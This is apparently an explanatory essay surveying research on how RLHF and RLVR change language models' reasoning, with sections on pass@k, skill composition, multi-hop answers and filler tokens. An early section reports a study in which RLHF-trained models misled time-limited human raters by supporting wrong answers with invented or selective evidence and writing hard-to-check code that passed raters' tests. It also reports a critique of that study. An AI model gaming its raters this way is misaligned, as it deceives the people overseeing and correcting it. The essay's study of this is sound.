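If RLHF mainly selects among answers the base model can already produce, its results depend heavily on whether raters prefer the right ones. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame, because they had told raters to reward humility.

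*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF increased raters' approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which raters had ten minutes to check.

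Raters also accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. On the reading task, the share of these wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose by 18 percentage points. After RLHF, the model more often supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. It also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tried.

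These results are less convincing than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the original code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. The language model received passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. But those judges had other aids, and Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the restriction.

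Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a chain of thought. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the part with human raters or the other two experiments. They accept that training on human approval can produce misleading answers.

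Their corrected experiment is some of the best evidence that RLHF can make a model more accurate. The reward model learned from general human preferences, and nobody rewarded the language model for matching an answer key. But Llama 3.1 could probably have answered many of these questions already. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting score mostly to their limited effort on the imitation stage. If so, RLHF brought out an ability the model had from pre-training.

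### Better raters and more detailed feedback

Wen and colleagues gave raters only three minutes to check an answer about a 5,000-token passage, so they arguably tested hurried raters rather than human feedback in general. The answer key for their reading test also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues treat untimed experts as the ideal but consider them too expensive for large-scale training.

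Help from AI can make ordinary raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The team also built an AI rater that searched the web, and let people decide the 280 sentences about which it was least confident.

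| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people deciding the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI rater's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Showing people only search results and quotations helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict, they relied on it too much and did worse than unaided people in the cases where it was wrong. In a later round, after more practice, unaided people got 82.7% right, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate.

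Jain and colleagues did not train a language model on the improved judgements. Checking a sentence against the web is also easier to divide into parts than checking a long argument. Their results still suggest that the accuracy of ordinary raters is not a fixed limit on RLHF.

Expert raters can reduce random error and also counter mistakes that other raters miss. Developers can compensate for random error by collecting more comparisons, but when most raters prefer the same fluent, incorrect answer, only a rater who notices the mistake can provide feedback against it.

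Feedback on individual steps also shows where the mistake is. Choosing the better of two 20-line proofs gives at most one bit of information. Marking the first wrong line, or reporting that there is none, gives up to $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits, and judging every line independently gives up to 20. With step-level feedback, a proof that reaches the right conclusion through bad reasoning no longer gets full credit. *FLASK* suggests that more advanced RLHF methods might help open models catch up with commercial ones in logical thinking.

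Raters can also write out what is wrong with an answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model uses a person's comments to produce several revisions of its answer, and the revision that best follows the comments becomes a training example. This only works if the model can already use the comments. On the simple task of removing specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest about 1%.

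The more carefully experts check each step, the more RLHF resembles RLVR with a slow and expensive checker. A mathematician who verifies every line of a proof gives nearly the same signal as the proof checker Lean. Human feedback could in principle teach whatever automatic checks can teach, as long as people can do the checking, but people can check far fewer answers than a program can.

### Text and human feedback with nothing else

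GPT-4, as OpenAI released it in 2023, is probably the closest well-known example of a large model trained only on text and human feedback. But OpenAI also used automatic classifiers to reward safe behaviour, and it disclosed little about the model's training.

GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. It also solved 92% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, though OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in the pre-training data. It was much weaker on problems that need a longer chain of original steps. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition, it scored 30 out of 150, which is the average score from random guessing, although it scored 60 on the more advanced AMC 12.

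Training on text and RLHF gave GPT-4 broad competence, including some reasoning when it wrote out its working, but not reliable performance on hard problems with many steps. The exam average changed little after RLHF, so most of the competence seems to have come from the base model. Better human feedback might have raised GPT-4's scores on the hard problems, but there is no direct evidence of how much.

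Results from 2023 don't show what the same training method would achieve now. Lambert says that much of the feedback in "RLHF" today comes from AI models, and that developers have shifted their effort towards RLVR. To find out, a developer could apply only RLHF with human raters to a strong 2026 base model and test it on hard problems. The model would probably do far better than GPT-4, because base models have improved so much. But unless the developer removed reasoning models' worked solutions from the pre-training text, some of that improvement could come indirectly from rewards for correct answers.

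## Models before and after training on checked answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without human feedback or worked solutions to imitate first. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the requested format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per problem, up from 15.6% before training, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. They were also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with some worked examples.

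A model can therefore become very good at competition mathematics without RLHF. But V3-Base already gave the correct answer about one time in six before RLVR. RLVR may have taught the model to reason, which would make it the missing "separate reasoning" stage. Or RLVR may have made the model do reliably what pre-training had taught it to do occasionally, which would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

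The training algorithm, GRPO, is compatible with both. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the others, so the problem does not change the weights.

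### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers tested what a base model could already do by letting it try each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, while its pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model has the higher pass@k until $k = 35$, where the base model overtakes it.

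In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Here, pass@128 shows which problems the model can solve at all. A high pass@128 is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 128 answers is right.

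### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted these curves for real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B) to versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. The tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. The researchers also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

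The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO. These are the GRPO results on 821 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH, which they had kept out of training, and on the easier MATH500:

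| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps the two models were nearly level at $k = 256$, and the trained one was slightly ahead on MATH500, so the base model's advantage was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The trend during training is more convincing. Pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 kept falling, which is what would happen if training made the model more reliable but less likely to produce rare solutions.

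A base model could also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They chose GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6.

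The trained 7-billion-weight model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The base model solved all of those and 4 others. Yue and colleagues conclude that every reasoning path in the trained model already exists in the base model. They tested this directly using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, and found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to produce. But the test covered only two problems, which is very little support for such a general claim.

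Training a model to imitate a stronger one, called distillation, had a different effect. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on R1's solutions, and it stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can add new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR cannot. However, R1 was itself trained with RLVR from a far larger base model. The comparison shows that a small model can learn more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own attempts, but it doesn't show where the stronger model's reasoning came from.

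### The invisible leash

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model writes. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied how much this keeps a model close to its starting point.

Researchers counted which questions a model gained and lost the ability to solve, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total. For most of the mathematical questions, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers each. They mainly studied ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had unusually long training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL could still solve 2,388 that the starting model could solve. It gained 48 and lost 175.

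On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% against the starting model's 4% at the first attempt, but 30% against 40% after 1,024. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Losses outnumbered gains for every model in the study, though the margins were small for the largest models, which have 14 billion weights. One of these had 8 gains and 23 losses, and another had 16 gains and 23 losses.

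Part of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of containing a success. Two runs of the same model would therefore give different results on such a question almost half the time. Chance produces gains as often as losses, so it cannot explain the gap between 48 and 175, but it could explain much of the gap between 16 and 23.

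ProRL's starting model was also not strictly a base model, since it had already learned from R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by imitation and another by RLVR on the same dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RLVR copy solved 40.8% and the imitation copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation copy solved 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and the RLVR copy 55.2%.

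### Lucky guesses and overtraining

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A model's guesses are better than random, so a high pass@1024 on AIME may be weak evidence that it can reason.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied misled raters), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was correct too. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version, and had a smaller language model check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, as in Yue and colleagues' results, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025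 up to $k = 1{,}024$. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data was collected.

They also explain how rewarding only right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which reaches it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above this and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning. The argument fails when flawed reasoning reliably produces right answers. After 180 steps of their own training run, a substantial share of the right answers to easy questions still came from flawed reasoning.

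Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores on AIME, but they do not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is almost impossible. Wen and colleagues found little difference on the easier mathematical tests and no improvement on Minerva, which they attribute to training on purely mathematical problems with whole-number answers. Their checker had been trained on R1's solutions, so it may also have been more likely to accept reasoning in the style of a trained model. Yue and colleagues had people read the solutions, but only for a few dozen problems.

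Another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), accepts that pass@256 falls but attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves. This training makes alternative solutions less likely, whether or not the model is learning anything new elsewhere. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both tests.

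This is good evidence that the narrowing is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a problem with no successes in 256 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 1%. Raising that rate to 5% would make the problem look newly solvable. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and much of their remaining disagreement is about when a rare success counts as an ability.

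### The choices that training changes

If RLVR only sharpened the base model's existing preferences, it should be possible to get the same benefit without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with RLVR. On their 120 AIME test problems, training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The first test used a sampling method that exaggerates the base model's preferences by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. This added about 2 points on MATH500, while RLVR added 13. On AIME it brought no consistent gain over taking the most probable token each time. The method only approximates the sharpened probabilities, and it produced more unfinished and repetitive answers, so a better method might do more. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest form of the sharpening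 view.

Next they let the base model write the solution, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens, which raised accuracy to 18.4%, nine tenths of the gain. The first substitution was always "Alright", the word the trained model usually opens with. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other substitutions, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

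The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent means the trained model chose around 250 tokens in each one, and the base model continued from those choices. The base model could evidently carry out nearly all of the steps but could not reliably choose among them. In a long problem, making those choices may be most of what people mean by reasoning. The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

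*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved models' arithmetic by changing the final output probabilities, without reshaping their internal representations of errors. This is consistent with RLVR mostly redirecting abilities the models already have.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* describes a model with a billion weights that was trained to imitate GSM8K solutions that all contained deliberate errors. Its pass@2 was only 13.8%, but RLVR then raised it to about 60%, the same as for a model that had imitated correct solutions. RLVR reached 69.3% when the model was first trained on just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and 35.0% without any examples. The correct reasoning cannot have come from the false examples, so it came from pre-training or from RLVR itself. The grader accepted only answers in an exact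 format, which probably explains part of the benefit of having any examples.

### Combining known skills

Several groups have tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine rules in new ways, the last step on the scale from verbatim recall to reasoning. For example, suppose a model knows one function that doubles every letter of a string and another that reverses the string. The question is whether it can learn to apply both, turning "cat" into "ttaacc", and then go on to chains of three or four functions.

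Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used string functions of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. They count this as a new skill. Later studies suggest that the result depends on the model's starting point. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve separate algebra problems, then were given chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the examples the models had learned to imitate included some two-part chains. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate parts.

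*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a study from November, found the same pattern with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on composed examples, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50% with half as much training. On a simpler set of functions, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports gains on string functions when reinforcement learning follows training on worked examples of combinations.

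A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A few worked examples make early correct answers common enough for learning to begin. Yuan and colleagues' models presumably answered correctly often enough at the start, unlike the models in *Select and Improve*.

Training on separate skills does not seem to be enough either. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (September 2026) trained small models to update lists and other data structures. They trained one group on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, and another on whole sequences, such as making that insertion, deleting the first item and then inserting a 5. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences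 improved performance on both sequences and single operations. On the hardest task, merging the results of several branches, the scores of the models trained on single operations fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

*OMEGA* (2025) had already found something similar in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. The obvious remedy is to reward models for combining skills, as *Composition-RL* (2026) does by joining existing problems with checkable answers into harder ones and training on those.

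Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined which combinations of skills a model learns. They used Countdown, a game in which the player reaches a target number by combining given numbers. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 41 as (5 × 7) + (2 × 3), or 76 as 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)). The first solution splits into two small tasks of equal size, while the second nests each task inside the right-hand side of another. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and produce solution shapes that were not in their training. They mastered the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, a difference that a single pass@k score would not show.

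All these models except the smallest were pre-trained partly on unknown data, which might have included the supposedly new combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes that doubt by using a transformer whose training data the researchers controlled completely. The model first learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, and then received rewards only for correct final answers. It then solved new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct answers, without the rest of the reinforcement learning procedure, helped at first but then stopped improving it.

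RLVR can therefore do more than make familiar solutions more frequent. But the skills it combines come from earlier training, and the model usually needs to have some success at combining them before RLVR starts.

### A test built to settle the question

Given a thousand attempts, base models now solve nearly all the problems in the common mathematical tests, so these tests can hardly show whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test, *MATH-Beyond*, from problems that base models cannot solve.

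They began with 53,682 problems from two public collections and kept those with clear whole-number answers. They then discarded every problem that a distilled 7-billion-weight model could solve in 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To check the official answers, they kept only problems on which a stronger OpenAI model reached the same answer. Finally, they had every model in a large collection, none with more than 8 billion weights, attempt each remaining problem 1,024 times. At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all the base models failed on 41. The problems cover ordinary school mathematics, and their median difficulty for people is 4 out of 10.

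For each trained model, the test consists of the problems that its own starting model failed. The score is the share that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Method | Problems its starting model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion weights) | RLVR | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL, first version (1.5 billion) | RLVR | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion) | RLVR | 115 | 10% |
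| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | RLVR | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

DeepScaleR's result is especially informative because some of these problems come from the collection its developers assembled for training. The model probably trained on them without ever producing a correct answer. Skywork's training encouraged more varied answers, which may be why it did better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a failure to explore. The distilled models show that networks of this size can learn to solve such problems from example solutions, although their training also differed in other ways.

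Even these low scores may overstate what RLVR adds. If a starting model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in the filter, and a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024. Some of the 5–10% could therefore be luck. Running each starting model again on the problems it failed would show how much. Skywork's 21% is harder to attribute to luck, but it needs the same comparison.

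For these models, the test shows fairly clearly that RLVR, as open research groups practised it in 2025, added few problems to those a small model could solve, while training it to imitate a stronger model added many.

### Small models and frontier models

Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has limited most studies to models with at most 32 billion weights. Their own training run used 32 processors for just over two weeks. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, has 671 billion weights, and the leading companies do not publish the size of their reinforcement learning runs. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the base model limits RLVR varies with the model, the task and the length of training. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to how RLVR affects the largest ones.

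It is unclear whether results from smaller models understate or overstate what RLVR adds to larger ones. DeepSeek found that the R1-Zero method worked poorly on a model with 32 billion weights, which suggests that RLVR achieves more with a stronger base model. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR's advantage over imitation narrowed between 7 and 32 billion weights, and suggests that in larger models RLVR mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample. But those tests used school-level problems that the larger models already got right nearly 90% of the time, which left little room for an advantage.

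The length of the problems matters too. Suppose a solution depends on 50 decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 50 right about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model will succeed about 8% of the time. In one sense, training has only reweighted decisions the base model could already make, but the trained model can now solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

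AIME solutions are short enough that a thousand attempts can make up for much of a model's lack of judgement. This is probably not true of the open research problems that reasoning models have solved, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot sample the base models behind those results.

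## Answers given with and without written working

A reasoning model's score depends both on what its network can do in a single forward pass and on what it gains by writing out its working first. Researchers can separate the two by making the model answer immediately, or by letting it write out its working and then altering that text.

### Two facts in one forward pass

Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. A model that has learned both facts could combine them, without writing out the steps, to identify the country that hosted the Games in the year Johansson was born. But it could also answer "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's, or because it is a good guess for any question about host countries.

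Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that removes most of these shortcuts. They discarded every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents they searched. They also excluded a correct answer if the model gave the same answer with the name removed from the question. The score is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly immediately, counting only those where it knows both facts.

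GPT-4o scored 7.6% over the whole test when it had to answer without writing out the first step, compared with 92.8% when it could write it out. Without written working, it scored 84.5% when the middle step was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is, but 5.7% when the middle step was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were similar.

The 7.6% mostly describes questions about years, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 in the test. Only 166 go through a country, so the 84.5% comes from a small sample. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because the training text more often presents facts about countries together.

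Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he doubts a language model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, since "that's a much harder task than just guessing the solution". For these questions, guessing is harder. GPT-4o can easily write the year and then the answer, but it nearly always fails when it answers directly.

Yang and colleagues also studied OLMo 7B, a small open model whose pre-training text is public, so they could be sure that no training sequence had contained both the starting point and the answer. In 110 cases the model learned both facts and was not guessing. In 13 of these, it combined them correctly at some point during pre-training, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. Next-token prediction can therefore produce this ability without any later training, though only weakly in a model of this size. Models could not combine pairs of invented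 facts at all without written working.

Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). In his January 2026 results, discussed in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. GPT-4 had managed about 10% of the two-step questions. Every model was close to guessing on four-step questions. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

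The kind of step matters as much as the number of steps. For example, Leonhard Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube is 76 + 6 = 82. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of such two-fact sums correctly. On similar questions that asked for the element with that atomic number (lead, in this example), its accuracy fell to 36%. A network can look up both numbers at once, in the same layers, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum.

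Looking up facts in sequence seems to be harder than following a chain. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time.

### Longer chains and looped networks

In September 2026 an independent tester made up 24 questions with longer chains and put them to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off. One asks for a chemical element whose atomic number matches the length of an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, the model has to start from the German city of Ulm:

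1. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
2. The Danube flows through Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade, and Belgrade is the furthest downstream.
3. Belgrade's airport bears the name of Nikola Tesla.
4. "Tesla" has five letters.
5. Element number 5 is boron.

Astra answered correctly in 62% of 50 attempts and Sol in 4%. The tester also tried versions that start earlier or later in the chain:

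| Starting point | Steps | Attempts per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birthplace (Ulm) | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |

Astra could not have memorised the answers because the questions were new, but it could have skipped steps. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess Tesla without working through the earlier steps. If Astra had always done that, the starting point should hardly have affected its accuracy, but accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the chain grew. Guessing would achieve close to 20%, since most surnames have between four and ten letters and the answer is probably one of about seven elements.

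This test is a demonstration rather than a measurement because it has only 24 questions, all written by one person. The fifty attempts at the question about Ulm provide a lot of evidence about that question but little about five-step questions in general. The four versions in the table also come from a handful of questions that the tester chose as the most instructive. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, but neither model ever decoded a message in a letter code that the prompt explained with a single example.

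One possible reason for Astra's improvement is its architecture. An ordinary transformer runs each token through its layers once, while a looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers, feeding each round's output into the next. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs all 22 of its layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of sequential computation but stores the weights of only 22. Some designs repeat the layers a fixed number of times, and in others the network sets the number for each token.

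Looping could help with chains of facts in particular. A looped network runs its early layers again, so if it works out "Belgrade" in a later layer, it could still look up the name of the city's airport in an early one. Looping appears to add computation rather than memory, since in experiments from 2025 it improved networks' results on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how many facts they could store.

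The news site The Information reported shortly before Astra's release that the model is looped, meaning that it repeats its layers, but this remains unconfirmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A looped network would fit that description, but so would an ordinary network with more layers. Better training could also explain much of the gap between Astra and Sol.

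If looping does explain the jump, the weakness of immediate answers would come largely from the architecture of earlier networks rather than from a limit on what text can teach. A looped network has no outside program and needs no written working or extra training stage. Astra can't settle whether looping explains the jump, because it is a reasoning model. Looping a fixed number of times would leave the theoretical limits on a single forward pass in place, since the depth would still be fixed.

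### Dots that help

Written working gives a model useful text to read and more computation before the answer. Researchers separate these two effects by replacing the working with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a small four-layer network lists such as 01, 10, 73, 27. The task was to determine whether any three items add up to 00 when each digit position is added separately and carries are dropped. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The network failed on longer lists when it had to answer immediately after the list, even with five times as much training. When a row of dots came between the list and the answer, its accuracy was 100%. On a second artificial task, dots raised accuracy to 94%.

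The dots work because the network processes every position in the text. It can add 10 and 73 at one dot, 10 and 27 at another, and so on for all the pairs. The next layer can then check whether some third item completes each pair. Because this all happens in parallel, dots, unlike written steps, cannot enable a model to solve problems outside the class TC0.

The network learned to use the dots only from training examples that listed the sum of every pair. It did not learn to use them from examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on ordinary tests, and Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from it.

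Later models do benefit, and without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models that had not gone through reinforcement learning for long chains of thought, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
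| Finding a letter in a name, such as the last letter of a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Adding two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |

Filler also accounts for part of Gemini 3 Pro's results. The 60% and 34% that Greenblatt reported came from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without those numbers, the model scored 46% and 18%.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question did not help. This makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because it has nothing to work on until the question appears. The result is hard to explain if the filler only signals that the question is difficult.

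The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), its activity encoded the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, its activity still encoded both numbers but not the sum. In the equations task, the researchers copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another that differed in one value. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, though only 6% of the answers became the other problem's answer.

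These results favour computation over retrieval as the explanation. Kambhampati's account requires words that could trigger retrieval, and a row of dots contains none. The gains from dots are also modest compared with what written working can achieve, such as GPT-4o's rise from 7.6% to 92.8%. Most of that rise probably came from having the middle step available as text.

### Tampering with the working

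If a model relies on its written steps to reach an answer, wrong steps should lead to wrong answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's laboratory, tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used a standard search program called A* to solve each maze and record every square it examined, with its distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. One network learned to write this record and then the path. For another, the team gave each maze the record of a different maze.

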